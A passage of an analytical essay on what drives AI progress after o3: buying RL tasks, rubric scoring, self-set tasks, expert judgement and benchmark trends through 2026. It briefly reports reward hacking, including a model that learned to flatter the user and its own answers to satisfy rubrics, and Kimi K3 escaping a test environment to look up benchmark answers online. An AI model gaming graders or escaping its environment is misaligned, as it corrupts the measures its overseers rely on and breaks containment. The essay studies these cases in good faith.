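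The task also has to be the right difficulty for the model. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible or just too hard for now. To find out which, the builder may need another person to try to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a laboratory might replace the task with a harder one.

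A task is more reusable than a written reasoning trace in one respect, because each new model can produce its own attempts at it. But an easy task soon stops being useful for training a strong model, so laboratories have to keep buying or making new ones.

### What laboratories pay

Barber and Denain collected prices from their interviews and from earlier reporting.

| Purchase | Reported price |
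|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for a model to practise on | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The price for website copies comes from SemiAnalysis, which also counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, even 500 copies would cost only $10 million.

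The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200–$2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. By comparison, DeepSeek listed about 88,000 questions for R1-Zero, most of which needed only an answer key.

Companies that sell human-labelled data, including Mercor and Surge, now sell environments too. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, the usual price of a task would cover roughly 2 to 24 hours of an expert's time if the expert received all of it.

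These are large sums for human work, but laboratories spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, so its $1 billion isn't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that price isn't what stops laboratories from buying more tasks.

Suppliers say the difficulty is quality control. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were "just using LLMs". Laboratories may therefore pay for human expertise but receive a model's work, so someone with the right knowledge has to check it.

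### Better tasks or more of them

Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, argues that laboratories should pay more for each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), its staff estimate what it will cost to train on one:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

They assume that a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, for a total of $2,400 in compute. They argue that it would be foolish to spend that much compute on a poor task because it costs only $100. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on cheap contractors and automatic generation.

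Mechanize would profit if laboratories took this advice, and several assumptions in its essay raise the estimate. The essay attributes the group size of 64 to R1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 attempts per question, which would lower the total to $600. The $15 was the retail price of Grok 4's output. Erdil and colleagues use it because a company could sell the same compute to customers, but the chips and electricity may cost the company much less. An estimate published by Redwood Research puts the compute for a hard software task at about $10 to $1,000, although one reader thought this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

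The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If training on a task costs hundreds of dollars, it makes sense to spend a similar amount on making sure the task works. Barber and Denain found prices mostly below $2,000, which is somewhat lower than Mechanize predicted but far more than a simple maths question would cost.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* doesn't estimate how many tasks a laboratory needs, but the same three people addressed this in an earlier essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). They estimated that R1's training problems would take a person about six years of continuous work, and that RL on the scale of frontier pretraining would need about 10,000 years' worth. To supply it, they suggested having models rebuild existing software from a description and checking each copy against the original program. Because people have already written the originals, nobody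 has to write a new answer key for each task.

### Scoring with a rubric

Much professional work has no test suite. For such work, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a model can check each attempt against it. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, shows how this works on a large scale. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the score is:

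score = points earned / maximum points available

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for asking when the pain began and 2 for using plain language. It might subtract 8 for advising them to wait until tomorrow. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but asks no questions earns 12 of 16 points, or 75%. If it also suggests waiting until tomorrow, it falls to 4 points, or 25%.

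Writing a rubric takes much less expert time than marking every answer, because experts need to write it only once for each task. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in training, more than any group of doctors could have read. The model that applies the rubric still has to recognise whether an answer meets each criterion.

Models can also write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models turn reference answers into criteria and used those criteria as rewards for RL. On part of HealthBench, a model trained this way scored over a quarter higher than one trained on a judge's single overall rating. Rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer were less useful, so the expertise in the references still mattered.

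Rubrics are also open to reward hacking, because a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which used more than 10,000 rubrics from people and models, describes a model that learned to begin by praising the user's question and to praise its own answer. The researchers added a rubric that penalised such tricks. Such a fix works only after someone has noticed the trick, and a stronger model may find one that is harder to notice.

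In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. He doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model, so his impression is weak evidence about the cause, but it is what one would expect if a laboratory had trained heavily against model graders.

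### Tasks that models set themselves

A more ambitious way to reduce the need for human work is to have the model invent its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output. The solver sees some of these and must work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or writing a program that fits several input-output examples. Running the code shows whether the solution is right, so nobody has to supply an answer.

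The proposer earns a reward for puzzles that are hard but possible. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, then:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle earns 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, 0.5 if the solver gets it right half the time, and nothing if it is impossible or trivial. This scoring automates the difficulty check that human builders make for each software task.

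Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on maths and programming tests by 10.2 points, to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which was trained on problems people had collected. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, so the method helped larger models more. Absolute Zero removed only the human-made RL tasks, and all three models had still learned from human text and code in pretraining.

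The loop is less reliable when it can't check answers by running code. *R-Zero* (2025) trains one copy of a model to write maths questions and another to answer them, and treats the most common answer as correct. It raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 6.5 points. But over three rounds, as the questions moved towards the harder ones that the model most needed to learn from, the share of the answers treated as correct that really were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

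Laboratories can build software tasks automatically more safely because the tests already exist. *SWE-smith* (2025) takes working programs, introduces bugs, and keeps each bug that makes an existing test fail. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 code repositories. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful attempts at some of the tasks. The method still depends on human-written programs and tests, but laboratories don't have to commission them because people had already written them for other purposes.

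Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, built a similar production line for its model Kimi K2 to generate tools, tasks and demonstrations of their use in both simulated and real environments. For a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it ran RL across hundreds of subject areas and, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, built a shared platform for checking the quality of environments, so automated production evidently still needed quality control.

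Automatic construction can also fail. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have a model copy a website and get a buggy version that is useless for training. A capable model may also escape the environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked for a benchmark's answers online. A training environment with the same weakness would have rewarded the model for doing this.

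Self-set tasks therefore work best where a computer can check the result, as in maths and programming, which already had the most tasks. Self-set tasks have helped much less in the fields where experts are hardest to replace. One founder also told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't carry over well to other abilities.

### Judging research proposals

Expert judgement is harder to measure because there is no independent answer to compare it with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could predict which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions.

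Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each group of three proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

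The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77%. Different people had often rated the two proposals in a pair, so the estimate used a score for each proposal drawn from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

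A score of 60% on 92 pairs could be luck, because if all 19 models in the comparison had guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more effort in both settings, so extra test-time compute was generally a poor substitute for judgement here.

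Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared answers to different questions. That implies it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs that compared answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though the researchers had shown them a rubric with instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. So part of the gap came from a specific bias that developers might be able to correct.

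Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked. Even a good judge's decisions may therefore be poor training data if a model can imitate the pattern of choices without learning the reasons behind them.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. There are too few pairs for the order of the models to mean much, but there is little sign that progress on the general tests has carried over to this one.

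It is less clear that more human labels would solve the problem. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 135 proposals took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair that survived filtering. Each researcher still had only about ten minutes per proposal, and nobody carried out the proposed research to test the choices. The scarce input here is expert agreement that is reliable enough to train on, and a laboratory can't get that simply by hiring more experts.

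Models also showed weak judgement in other recent tests. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of little relevance and overrating the novelty of small changes. In the same exercise, 13 of the 16 participants working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can evidently save experts a lot of time, but experts still have to decide which of its results matter.

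### ARC Prize's revised view

By December 2025, ARC Prize's view was very different from Chollet's account of o3. In its review of that year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) held that reasoning systems could reliably automate any field without new science, as long as the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and the task provides feedback that a computer can verify.

A year earlier, Chollet had said that o3 depended on experts to label its reasoning. The 2025 review doesn't list such labels as a condition. According to the review, progress will still depend on human work, because collecting knowledge of a field and building verifiers for it are specialised and fairly expensive tasks. On this view, many problems AI could solve will remain unsolved for now because nobody thinks solving them is worth the cost.

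The two conditions fit DeepSeek's conclusion and the controlled experiments in which RL failed until pretraining had covered the basics of a new setting. But they are hard to test as a general claim. If a model fails in a field with a good verifier, one can always say it didn't know enough, unless someone has specified beforehand how much knowledge is enough.

ARC Prize's puzzles are supposed to require little prior knowledge. But when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have learned in training which colour stood for which number. ARC Prize concluded that familiarity with the public puzzles was helping models on the private ones, but it couldn't tell how much.

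The review also stated that human reasoning, unlike a model's, is not tied to knowledge. ARC Prize designed its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, around games that no model had seen, and expected models to need more actions than people even in games they could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched and surpassed people on the benchmark's measure of efficiency. Either the model's knowledge carried over to unfamiliar games better than ARC Prize had expected, or its training had included something similar enough. Either way, a lab would need less new material for each new task than a strict reading of the first condition suggests.

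### Removing one subject from training

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, provides a rare comparison of training with and without material on one subject. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose as post-training grew, though Moonshot hadn't set out to train that ability. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in mid-training and security tasks in the RL mix. Because it planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want to extend what hackers could do with AI, it removed both from the training of the version it released.

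Moonshot tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Maier reports that a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts.

| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
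| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. The loss looks larger in terms of failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the loss, because a less reliable model can still succeed on its second or third try.

The experiment didn't isolate human-written examples, so it isn't good evidence that they hardly matter. Moonshot removed text and RL tasks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also sorted the material by subject, not by who wrote it. Some of the removed text may have come from models, and much of what remained came from people, including all the general programming material. Finding a flaw in a program draws on many of the same skills as fixing one.

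K3.1 Pro also started from the pretrained K3, so it could still draw on what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. K3's training data may not be entirely human-written, though. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. If he is right, K3 could have learned some of its reasoning from another company's model.

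The comparison is stronger evidence about tasks than about traces. RL on other subjects raised the model's score from 33.3% to 81% without any security tasks that Moonshot could identify, although the model's earlier training also helped. A laboratory may therefore not need to buy tasks for every speciality if a neighbouring field has plenty of tasks and reliable tests. But hacking is a favourable case because it is close to programming and an exploit either works or doesn't. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a field such as law, where the neighbouring fields are also hard to score.

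## Did progress plateau after o3?

If o3's successors had depended on expert-written reasoning, they should have improved for a while and then stalled as the supply ran short. For a few months in 2025, o3 itself could have looked like the start of a stall. The version that OpenAI released in April scored well below the December preview on ARC-AGI-1. It did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles that ARC Prize had introduced the month before, scoring 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. On FrontierMath, OpenAI had reported about 25% in December, but Epoch AI's own test of the released model gave about 10%.

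OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was smaller than the preview and used less compute. A smaller model will score lower whether or not the company's research has stalled, so only later models could show whether progress had stopped.

### The grid puzzles

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly over the rest of 2025. The o3 figures below come from The Decoder, and the others come from ARC Prize's December review.

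| System | Tested | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added search by the company Poetiq | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90% on both, at a cost per puzzle that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

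Scores rose similarly in ARC Prize's yearly competition, where the organisers limit each entry to a small compute budget. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC trained further on each puzzle at test time and relied heavily on synthetic data. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

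These scores are a questionable measure of general reasoning. Models' familiarity with the public puzzles may have raised them, and the puzzles require no knowledge of human language. ARC Prize's 2025 review describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, which learns from one puzzle at a time and solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, about twelve times the released o3's score, although the two models were tested on different puzzles. Progress on these tests therefore can't show how much human writing a general-purpose model needs.

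### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The model sees a grid and a list of allowed actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can complete all the games. The best AI models scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

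The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. For each level it completes, the benchmark compares the number of actions it took with the number that people needed on their first try. As launched, the scoring also squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

If people need 20 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 4% for that level. A model can therefore complete levels and still score low. One that completed every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people would get 7.8%, the same score as Sol, so Sol's score doesn't establish that it solved fewer than one game in ten, as Alberto reads it. Scores also rise faster than efficiency. In the first example, halving the model's actions to 50 would quadruple its score to 16%.

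The early failures were still real. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine these observations to understand the game. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 confused a game about combining keys with Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

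Within nine months the picture had changed completely.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
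| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other adds a provider adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

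Some of this gain may come from training aimed at the benchmark. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It suggests that people may have labelled reasoning traces and useful actions from similar games, and that RL may then have rewarded exploration. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If The Decoder's guess is right, human-labelled reasoning contributed to one of the most striking results since o3.

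### Mathematics and paid work

FrontierMath has no such link to puzzle games, and its scores rose even further. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best result as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI has changed the set of problems since o3's first result of 25%, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, but that change can't plausibly explain most of the rise to 94%.

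The RL answer predicts the fastest gains in maths, where answers are easy to check. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, which are harder to score. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress since o3 therefore extends well beyond tasks with an answer key, though Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects.

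Broader measures also show no plateau. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes 80% of the time. Most members of a forecasting panel that Todd joined expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had shown progress speeding up in 2024. The faster trend lasted, though Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would.

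### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, AI has also gone beyond problems with known answers. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions used to study primes. A version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks.

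The proof is the clearest case so far of a model working with an exact verifier. A proof checker doesn't need to be given the answer in advance, and nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis mathematicians care about, but that statement is tiny compared with the proof. By the reasoning behind the earlier table of verifiers, a system with such a checker can make as many attempts as its compute allows without accepting more wrong answers.

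Claude had no expert's worked solution to this problem to learn from, because none existed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only reproduce reasoning people have already written. It fits better with the broader view that models build on human text, since Claude could draw on more than a century of published number theory.

Human guidance mattered too. In Mowshowitz's account of the proof, Alpöge describes steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Advice about where to look can greatly reduce the search required. If a model finds a usable approach once in a million attempts by itself, but once in a thousand after an expert rules out the hopeless ones, the expert has cut the computation by 99.9% without writing any of the proof.

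Readers can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed before it, so the proof doesn't settle how much search contributed. A better-trained model that needed few attempts and a weaker one that needed millions could produce the same 17 million lines. ARC Prize's organisers, whom Faisal cites, list the proof among signs that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. "Exhaustively" suggests a lot of search, but the organisers were describing the year's results in general.

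### Uneven results

Progress has been much more uneven on ordinary technical work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's own agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

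The low figure doesn't fit well with a simple version of the RL answer, in which code improves early because tests can check it. Code that serves a large model has to run quickly on particular hardware and fit into a system that many other engineers are changing. Testing it may take far longer than running a short program, which would make it harder to train on. OpenAI's percentages alone can't confirm that explanation.

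GPT-6 Astra's scores vary in a similar way. It reached 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development and similar work, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Designers usually make a new benchmark hard enough that current models fail much of it, so a lower score on one test doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse at that kind of work. Changes in scores on the same test over time are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so progress there hadn't stopped.

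The remaining failures have also become harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In one test, the model wrote six games for a tiny USB keyboard, although there were no public instructions for doing this. The author still found areas where the model falls well behind people, but no longer attributes them to simple errors or invented facts. This fits the weak results on TASTE, where models had to judge research proposals.

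### Why the record can't name the cause

Todd's original forecast, from March 2025, was that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, RL, test-time compute and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. He writes that all four have kept working so far. That supports his forecast, but because the four grew together, it doesn't show how much each contributed to progress.

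Suppose RL compute, the number of training tasks and test-time compute all grow tenfold with each new model, and the score rises by 30 points. RL compute might account for 25 of those points and the other two inputs for 5, or the reverse. Another tenfold increase in all three would fit both explanations equally well, so more data of this kind can't tell us which is right. To find out, we need to change one input while holding the others fixed, or at least find cases where they grew at different rates.

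Laboratories could do this, but they rarely publish the results. Outsiders can run some comparisons by holding a model fixed and changing its effort setting or the software around it.

### One model, several settings

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at several effort levels in both setups. Costs are for the full set of games, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Effort | Score, standard setup | Score, with adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, with adapter |
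|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the standard setup, going from medium to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 24 points and cut the cost by nearly half, with no change in training. Astra used more reasoning on each move but needed fewer moves, which reduced the total number of model calls and tokens. A graph of its score against total spending would slope downwards, the opposite of the usual curve for test-time compute.

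The software adapter made a larger difference than the effort level. At maximum effort, it added 36 points and reduced the cost by a third. With the adapter, the effort level hardly mattered, partly because every score was close to 100%.

OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model's score on the public games rose from about 13% to 38% when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history when it grew too long, instead of losing the oldest part. It also wrote fewer tokens.

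Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The totals are somewhat inflated because the method reran low-scoring games at a higher setting or with a stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, the improvement came without any change to the models' weights.

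Schema comes close to the program search that Chollet wanted in 2024, because running a program against past moves shows exactly where the program is wrong. Models that looked unable to understand new games had most of the necessary ability but lacked a good memory and a way to test their ideas. People supplied both by designing the software, which is another human contribution that neither of the two original answers about o3 includes.

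Extra computation isn't always useful. ARC Prize's 2025 review describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

### Successive models at similar cost

The opposite comparison holds spending roughly constant and changes the model. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, while o3 had scored 2.9% at $2.52 about seven months earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost nearly $20,000. GPT-6 Astra's run at its maximum setting cost about a third more and scored eight times as high. Prices also depend on a company's profit margin and the efficiency of its chips, so equal cost doesn't mean equal computation. Still, a bigger search budget can't explain gaps of this size.

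Comparing token counts avoids the problem of prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of long professional projects, but scored 6.2 points higher, so test-time search alone can't explain the gain.

Poetiq's result gives a rough estimate of what reaching 90% on ARC-AGI-2 through search alone would have cost. Its refinement loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold. That is roughly 14.5 points per tenfold increase in cost. If that rate had continued, which is a generous assumption, reaching 90% would have taken another 300-fold increase, to about $9,000 per puzzle. Within about seven months, newer models had passed 90% at a tiny fraction of that cost.

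These comparisons show that the model, its test-time budget and the software around it have each contributed. They don't show how much of the model's own improvement came from pretraining, RL compute, new tasks or any human-written reasoning the laboratory bought. As late as March 2026, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. Better pretraining was therefore not enough by itself, although it may have made the later RL more effective.

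### What forecasters expected

Todd compared 18 months of results with what different groups had predicted. The table shows five of his comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
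| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done well by expecting what these leaders promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months.

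The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3. The question was about problems on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. For the outcome, Todd uses OpenAI's September solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved a month after he wrote. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

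He gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or the slower one before it would continue, so his forecasts fell about halfway between them. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the curve he has in mind, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a good score than it looks. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example.

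The scoring is limited because Todd made only five formal forecasts and most of the measures are benchmarks, which companies try hard to improve. Three outcomes fell within Todd's ranges, and he expected too little progress in the other two. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, where AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Expecting slow progress is also different from expecting a plateau. Todd and others came closest to forecasting a plateau when they gave some weight to a return to the slower trend, which didn't happen.

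Some benchmarks can no longer show whether progress is continuing. A model that scores 97.6% on FrontierMath has almost no room to improve, so scores will flatten even if models keep getting better at mathematics. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

### The prediction that failed and the one nobody tested

If o3 had used up most of the gains available from expert-labelled reasoning, and experts couldn't supply more such reasoning fast enough, o3's successors should have stalled within a year or two. This form of the plateau prediction failed, because the successors kept improving in mathematics, programming, unfamiliar games and freelance projects.

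Chollet gave no date for a plateau. His remark implies that a model like o3 would stop improving if its developers ran out of new human-labelled reasoning. Nobody has tested this on frontier models, because laboratories kept paying for human work. That work included writing tasks and rubrics, and may have included writing reasoning traces. R1-Zero's training was a test of the claim, but at a smaller scale and only on problems whose answers were easy to check.

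The optimistic prediction about search, that progress would continue as long as someone paid for more computation at test time, is untested for a similar reason. No laboratory has published results from keeping o3's weights unchanged and spending a hundred or a thousand times as much on each question, because by the time that became affordable, a newer model gave better answers for less money.
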